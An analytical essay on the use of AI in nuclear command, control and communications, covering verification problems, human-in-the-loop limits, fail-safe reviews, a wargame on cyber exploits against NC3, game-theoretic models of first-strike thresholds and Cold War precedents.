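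The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a workshop of 30 specialists, who thought that the United States was at an early stage of modernizing its nuclear command system and that much of the system was too old to run modern AI. They saw a brief opportunity to decide where AI belongs in the system before engineers settle the design.

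Nuclear command systems have used simpler forms of AI for decades. Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, that early-warning systems use fixed rules to identify a missile launch and its path, and pass the result to human operators. A newer tool called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Other programs predict when equipment will break down, which the workshop participants considered a low-risk use. They were more worried about war planning, targeting and advice to decision-makers, where the stakes are high and there is little real data to check answers against.

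Engineers can inspect software that follows fixed rules and explain why a given input produced a given output, and formal proofs suit this kind of software best. It is much harder to prove that a neural network will recognise an attack, because nobody can define exactly what an attack looks like in the data. An enemy might also tamper with the network's training data. A government that adds machine learning to its warning system may therefore be adding the component it is least able to verify, while everything else is becoming easier to verify.

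US Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it plans to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", according to a statement quoted by Mishra and Reiner. It sees new digital engineering tools as a way to bring AI into its nuclear systems. It promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The government's main nuclear policy document from 2018 did not mention AI directly.

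### Why a human in the loop is not enough

A person can refuse to act on a false warning only if they have some reason to doubt it. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and that ground radars had shown nothing. Petrov was a useful safeguard because he had information that did not come from the faulty satellites.

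AI could remove that independence even if the person stays in place. If the same software filters the satellite data, radar tracks and intelligence reports, an officer who compares three screens is in effect consulting a single source. People also tend to trust machines too much. The Federation of American Scientists cites considerable research showing that people will follow a machine's instructions even when they can see obvious reasons not to. Operators who rely on AI for years may lose the skill to catch its mistakes. Advocates of AI hope it will give leaders more time to decide, but some participants in the workshop feared that faster analysis would encourage leaders to rush.

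The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams, points out that much of this influence comes from outside the command system. Governments already use AI for intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, and the results shape what leaders believe about an enemy's intentions before they face a decision about nuclear weapons. Williams doubts that control is meaningful if leaders depend on AI assessments they have no time to question.

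An attacker might influence a president's decision by corrupting the information behind it, without interfering with the president's authority. This is a serious danger, but disarming a country this way would not be easy. To keep the country from responding, the attacker would have to suppress true warnings from every source it trusts. False warnings would be easier to create, but they would probably put all three legs on alert.

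### Fail-safe reviews and other safeguards

The workshop participants knew of no American guidance or measures for judging proposals to use AI in NC3. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends that the government develop both and keep AI out of the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority. It also recommends turning "human control" into technical requirements, investing in training, and opening talks with other nuclear powers. Its most useful recommendation may be to compare each AI proposal with simpler alternatives. For instance, a decision not to rely on launch on warning would give a president far more time than faster software could.

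Mishra and Reiner mostly describe how the armed forces use AI and offer no programme of reform. But they note that nuclear planners have traditionally preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. That would be a good standard for new systems too. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), in the Arms Control Association's magazine *Arms Control Today*, argues that states need cooperative agreements to turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

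Williams proposes fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and regular examinations of whether a country's nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The US Defense Department commissioned one at the end of the Cold War, led by former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to hold such reviews and to cover AI in them. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended, engineers can test them adequately, and human judgement is central to decisions. Williams thinks AI may have made all three assumptions unsafe.

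Reviews of this kind mainly address the "never" half of nuclear control, which is preventing accidental or unauthorized launches. A system could pass such a review and still be easy for an attacker to cut off, and an extra confirmation step that prevents an unauthorized launch may give an attacker one more thing to block. However, reviewers would have to find out where each system uses AI and which systems share software or suppliers, and a government needs the same information to judge whether one fault could cut off several legs. It would therefore make sense for the same reviewers to examine both dangers.

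### What is known about Russia and China

Outsiders know far less about AI in Russian and Chinese command systems. By 2025 all of the five largest nuclear powers except Russia had endorsed the principle that humans, not machines, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China did so in a joint statement by Presidents Xi and Biden in November 2024. The statements do not define human control, and no state can check whether another is following the principle.

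Russia's Perimeter system dates from the 1980s, so it is not evidence of modern AI. China's new early-warning network is an obvious candidate for machine learning, but China has not published how the network processes its data. At the American workshop, experts on China discussed whether anything China did with AI should change how the United States used it in its own system. There is a good case that it should not, because an unverifiable American warning system is no safer if China has one too.

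Some of the workshop's participants feared that secrecy would lead states to assume the worst about their rivals, for example that a rival had connected its warning sensors directly to an automatic launch system. A state that believed this might be less willing to attack the rival's command system, but in a crisis it would also be quicker to believe that a launch was under way.

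## What leaders would do with a promised capability

Leaders who cannot be certain of success have to judge whether their chances are good enough, given what they think they would gain, what they could lose, and what they expect to happen if they wait. A 95% chance of disarming a rival might be far too low in peacetime but high enough in a crisis.

### The decision threshold

Suppose that a successful strike gains the attacker *V*, that a failed one costs it *D*, and that waiting changes nothing. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected gain from striking is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D*. Striking beats waiting only if this is above zero, which requires

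*p* > *D* / (*V* + *D*)

The chance of success must exceed 0.99 if leaders consider failure 99 times as bad as success is good, but only 0.9 if they consider it nine times as bad. *V* and *D* measure how much leaders care about each outcome, so two leaders with the same intelligence reports could reach opposite decisions.

A military staff may use a lower standard than a president should. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites evidence from the historian David Rosenberg that American planners in the early 1960s wanted up to 97% assurance of destroying their first 200 targets. If that meant an independent 97% chance for each target, six would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be about 0.2%. Such a plan might be excellent for fighting a war that had already started but poor for disarming an enemy.

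### The cost of waiting

Waiting can also be dangerous. Let *r* be the chance that the rival will strike if the attacker holds back, and suppose that being struck costs as much as a failed strike. Waiting then has an expected cost of *rD*, and the threshold falls to

*p* > (1 − *r*) × *D* / (*V* + *D*)

With *D* at 99 times *V*, even a moderate fear of attack makes a large difference.

| Chance that the rival will strike anyway | Chance of success needed |
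|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% |

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), the RAND economist Ellsberg asked how likely an enemy attack must seem before striking first looks better than waiting. He called this probability the "critical risk". It equals the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck, with both losses measured against peace. In the example above, a leader promised a 60% chance of success would prefer to strike once the risk of an enemy attack exceeded about 39%. If the promised chance rose to 90%, the critical risk would fall to about 9%. A capability that nobody would use in peacetime could therefore make a crisis much more dangerous.

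In the extreme case, if leaders believed that catastrophe was coming whatever they did, *D* would no longer count against striking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) found a similar effect in a model of the race to build artificial general intelligence. If a disaster would hurt every competitor equally, making it worse does not persuade any of them to wait. The result does not apply to most nuclear crises, because a failed strike would cause retaliation that waiting might have avoided.

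Leaders may also object to killing millions of people even if the strike works. If they give this moral objection a weight of *M* whether or not the strike succeeds, the original threshold rises to (*D* + *M*) / (*V* + *D*). If *M* is greater than *V*, the threshold exceeds 100%, so no capability is reliable enough to justify a strike.

### A wargame with 580 players

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied how people behave when promised a way to disable an enemy's NC3. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at institutions including the US Naval War College, Stanford and Sandia National Laboratories, and in countries including Norway and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American, 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience, and about one in six had nuclear expertise.

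Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary country, Our State, with roles such as head of state and minister of defence. Its neighbour, Other State, was equally powerful, and both had a nuclear triad. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed region of Our State and declared the region its own. In the second, Other State invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 kinds of action, and the players then answered a survey.

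The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: a cyber exploit against Other State's NC3, a vulnerability in its own NC3, both, or neither. They told teams with the exploit that it had a high probability of success and would cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told teams with the vulnerability that Other State held such an exploit against them, and described it in nearly the same words.

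| Team's condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Exploit use, first scenario | Exploit use, second scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about half as often | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | none supplied | none supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | none supplied | none supplied | 0% |

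No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81% of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert, including almost 90% of those with an exploit. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

Most players on vulnerability-only teams in the first scenario, and about half in the second, said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. One player doubted whether "our nuclear deterrence was real". Many researchers had expected the vulnerable teams to be the most dangerous, because they might fire their weapons before losing control of them.

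The exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to attack Other State's ability to use nuclear weapons. Twenty of these relied on a cyber attack against its NC3, and 19 combined one with other attacks, such as air strikes. The other four planned no cyber attack, and the researchers had not given any of them an exploit. Players often considered a cyber attack less likely than bombing to escalate the conflict, because it was harder to see or trace.

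### How much the wargame can show

Schneider and colleagues blame the aggressive plans partly on overconfidence. But they had told the players that the exploit would probably work, so relying on it was not clearly a mistake. Better evidence of overconfidence comes from teams that had no exploit. Just over 30% of them included one in their plans for the second scenario, although nobody had told them that it existed or would work. Some vulnerable teams also planned to repair their systems, even though they had been told that it was unclear how to do so.

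Few teams used nuclear weapons. If the researchers divided the teams evenly, each condition had about 28, so 21% would be about six teams and 11% about three. With so few teams, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 41% for teams with only an exploit, and from 2% to 28% for teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. The game therefore cannot show that adding a vulnerability to an exploit makes nuclear use less likely. There is stronger evidence that having an exploit makes nuclear use more likely. If nine teams used nuclear weapons and the exploit had no effect, the chance that all nine would have had one is about one in 700.

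It is harder to judge how realistic the game was. A session lasted about three hours, Other State never responded, and the players' families were not in danger. Real leaders might be much more cautious. They would also have staff to challenge the promised success rate, which the players had to accept. Schneider and colleagues deliberately tested an extreme case and say such an exploit is unlikely to exist unless a country's NC3 is highly centralized and has very few backups.

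But the groups restrained some of their members. One player proposed using the exploit to remove Other State's second strike and then attacking it with nuclear weapons, but the rest of the team refused. Another reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use the arsenal. A leader whose ministers are afraid to disagree would lack this check.

The most important result may be that teams were much more willing to use the exploit than nuclear weapons. More than four-fifths of those with an exploit used it in the second scenario, while most of them avoided a nuclear attack. They may have thought they were choosing the cautious option, but a real rival could see the same cyber attack as the start of a nuclear war.

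### The cyber commitment problem

A state with such an exploit might prefer to use it as a threat, but a rival that learned enough to believe the threat could repair the weakness. Gartzke and Lindsay contrast this with a nuclear missile, which a government can parade through its capital without making the missile much easier to stop. A vaguer cyber threat would reveal less but might look like a bluff.

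They call the difficulty the cyber commitment problem because the victim cannot credibly promise to leave the weakness alone after learning about it. They compare it to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor. Japan could not use its planned attack to bargain with the United States, because the Americans would have moved their ships once they knew of it.

If the intruder keeps its access secret, the two sides disagree about who would win a war, and both may refuse to back down. The victim's allies may also take risks they would avoid if they knew about the access. The outcome depends on whether the intrusion is real and on what the victim discovers.

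| What the victim believes | If there is no intrusion | If the intrusion is real |
|---|---|---|
| Its system is secure | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely, because the two sides disagree about who would win |
| An intruder is inside and it cannot remove them | The rival may gain by bluffing, or the victim may strike while it thinks it still can | The intruder may extract concessions, or the victim may strike while it thinks it still can |
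| It has removed an intruder | Distrust grows | Distrust grows |

The wargame supports only part of this theory. Teams with an exploit became more aggressive, as Gartzke and Lindsay would expect. But the researchers told every vulnerable team about its weakness, so no team played the victim that wrongly believes its deterrent is intact. Gartzke and Lindsay also say that a victim may compromise if it learns of its weakness, which fits the vulnerable teams' restraint.

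The commitment problem may also be less severe for NC3 than for ordinary computers. Repairs followed within weeks of Stuxnet's discovery, but a government might need years to repair a nuclear command system, so an attacker could reveal a weakness and still have time to exploit it. AI could reduce the problem further if it helped the attacker quickly find another weakness. But the victim could respond within days by sending more submarines to sea or changing who may order a launch.

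### Soper's model

*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Soper 2017) models these ideas as a game of chicken. Two states in a nuclear crisis can each stand firm or submit. Each state most wants to stand firm while the other submits, followed by a compromise in which both submit, and then submitting alone. The worst outcome is nuclear war, which happens if both stand firm. Soper then gives each state some chance of stopping the other's launch by cyber attack.

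Suppose that winning is worth 1, compromise 0, submitting alone −1 and nuclear war −100. Standing firm becomes a state's best choice, whatever its rival does, once its chance of stopping the rival's launch exceeds

(loss from war rather than submitting) / (that loss + gain from winning rather than compromising)

which is 99 / (99 + 1), or 0.99. This has the same form as the decision threshold for a first strike. If only one state passes the threshold, it stands firm and the other submits. If both pass it, both stand firm. If neither does, the game works much as it would without cyber weapons. Soper expects the threshold to be close to 1 in nuclear crises, so a cyber capability would have to be extremely reliable to change the result.

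One of the model's results seems reassuring, because it shows that cyber weapons can make both states bolder without raising the chance of a full nuclear exchange. Below the threshold, each state may choose at random between standing firm and submitting, with probabilities set so that neither can gain by changing its own. In the example without cyber weapons, each stands firm 1% of the time, so the chance of nuclear war is one in 10,000. If each state then acquires a 50% chance of stopping the other's launch, each stands firm 2% of the time. The chance that both stand firm rises to four in 10,000, but both launches succeed in only a quarter of those cases, so the chance of a full nuclear exchange stays at one in 10,000.

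However, this figure counts only cases in which both launches succeed. If only one side's launch succeeds, Soper treats the side that suffers the attack as if it had merely submitted. If we count these one-sided attacks, the chance that at least one state suffers a nuclear attack triples to three in 10,000. Soper also tries a version in which a state that fails to stop an enemy launch suffers the full harm of nuclear war.

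In that version, even a capability well below the threshold can affect a crisis. A state's resolve is the highest risk of nuclear war it would accept rather than submit. With the same payoffs and a rival that has no cyber capability, resolve rises as follows.

| Chance of stopping the rival's launch | Highest risk of war the state would accept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 98% | 99% |

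Soper also considers states that do not know how capable their rivals are. If neither state thinks its rival is likely to have a powerful cyber weapon, the game can settle into a pattern in which one state always stands firm, even when its own cyber weapons are weak, and the other stands firm only when its own are powerful. The first state will then sometimes stand firm without realizing that its rival is strong, which is close to the danger that Gartzke and Lindsay describe.

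The model calculates what rational states would do if they knew their chances of success, but a state attacking NC3 would have to guess them. A state that wrongly believed it had passed the threshold would stand as firm as one that had.

### How defenders might react

A government can fear a weapon without proof that it works. Suppose its warning sensors are certain to detect a real attack but also have a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on any given day. If officers think there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a real attack that day, an alarm means there is about a 9% chance that an attack is under way. If reports about a rival's AI, even completely false ones, lead officers to raise their initial estimate to 5%, the same alarm means an 84% chance.

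The danger is greatest if the government also expects to lose its weapons or its communications unless it acts immediately. Ellsberg warned that when one side's forces are very vulnerable, even an ambiguous warning might make a first strike look rational to the other side. His example was an American proposal to put unprotected missiles in Europe, which would have been useful in an American first strike but easy for the Soviet Union to destroy. The Soviets would have had more reason to fear an attack and would have needed less evidence of one before striking first. An exploit against NC3 has a similar drawback, because it is most useful to the side that attacks first and may be worthless once the victim discovers it.

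Each side may also worry about the other's fear. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined whether this could have a "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial chance of attack grows. An attacker can do little to break the cycle because it cannot prove that it has no secret access to its rival's systems.

A frightened government may raise its alert level, move its mobile launchers out of their garrisons or prepare to launch on warning. These steps would make a disarming strike harder, but they could also look like preparations for an attack. An attacker may raise its alert level too. In the wargame, nearly all the teams with an exploit put their forces on nuclear alert in the second scenario. A real rival would probably notice this and might disperse its forces before the attack.

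In the wargame's first scenario, vulnerable teams went on alert no more often than teams with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability, so the game does not confirm that vulnerable states go on alert more readily. It does show that some people will loosen control over nuclear weapons when they distrust their communications. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability in that scenario gave lower commanders authority to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell Other State. Other teams wanted automatic systems like Russia's Perimeter. Schneider and colleagues do not give a percentage for these choices, so it is unclear how common they were.

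Such arrangements can deter an attacker, but they can also turn a computer failure into a nuclear war. The team that authorized retaliation for an attack on its NC3 would have relied on its commanders to tell a cyber attack from a fault. When American crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 missiles in 2010, they could not immediately tell which it was.

Automation might also be useful for making threats. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which British members of parliament and the public considered a scenario where Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to its aid. Automating the threat made respondents more willing to back down, but members of parliament did not find an automated threat significantly more credible than an ordinary explicit one, even though they found it more effective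 (*Out of the Loop Again*, 2025). If a government automated its launches to protect itself from an attack on NC3, its neighbours would therefore have reason to worry that it might also use the system to threaten them.

Leaders also have safer ways to respond. Ellsberg recommended measures that protect a country's ability to retaliate without making a first strike much more effective, such as submarines and hardened missiles. Schneider and colleagues suggest spreading command systems across more nodes and links, which would also make attackers less sure of success. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could help operators recognise a faulty sensor but may not understand the political context of a warning. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article for Air Force Magazine, Schelling argued for forces that do not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when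 warning lights flash, and a government with such forces can wait and check whether the warning is real.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union, even when it blockaded West Berlin in 1948, although the mathematician John von Neumann and others favoured attacking before it could build an arsenal.

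The risks of an attack help explain this restraint. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. In 1949 a military committee concluded that bombing 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Moral objections also mattered. In 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the strategy paper NSC-68 rejected a preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

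However, the American nuclear monopoly is limited evidence about what a government would do with a lead in AI. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to take until about 1953 to build a bomb, so leaders thought they had years to decide. A government whose AI lead might last six months could feel much more pressure to act. The monopoly also involved only one country, and its leaders might have chosen differently if they had expected a quick and nearly bloodless victory.

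The Berlin crisis of 1961 is a closer comparison, because by then the Soviet Union could retaliate. The United States was still far ahead. It had more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs, according to The American Prospect (1994), while the latest intelligence suggested that the Soviets had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) shows that Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, proposed planning for a limited nuclear strike on those missiles in case the crisis turned violent. President Kennedy asked whether such a strike was feasible, but was more interested in avoiding nuclear war.

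In a later interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen said that he and his colleagues "weren't very confident" the plan would work. Soviet missiles took time to prepare for launch, so American aircraft might have destroyed them first, but it was hard to be sure that crews had not already begun. He also distinguished between making the plan and wanting to carry it out. Some of his colleagues objected that making a plan is the first step towards using it. Kaysen thought they had a point, but worried that without a limited plan, the president's only alternative would be an enormous strike.

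In 1961 the Americans lacked information about a small number of missiles that they believed they had found. An attacker on a modern nuclear command system would need to find out far more, and leaders as careful as Kennedy would probably hold back too. But Kennedy never had to decide whether to use the plan in a war that had already begun, because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his deadline over Berlin in October 1961.
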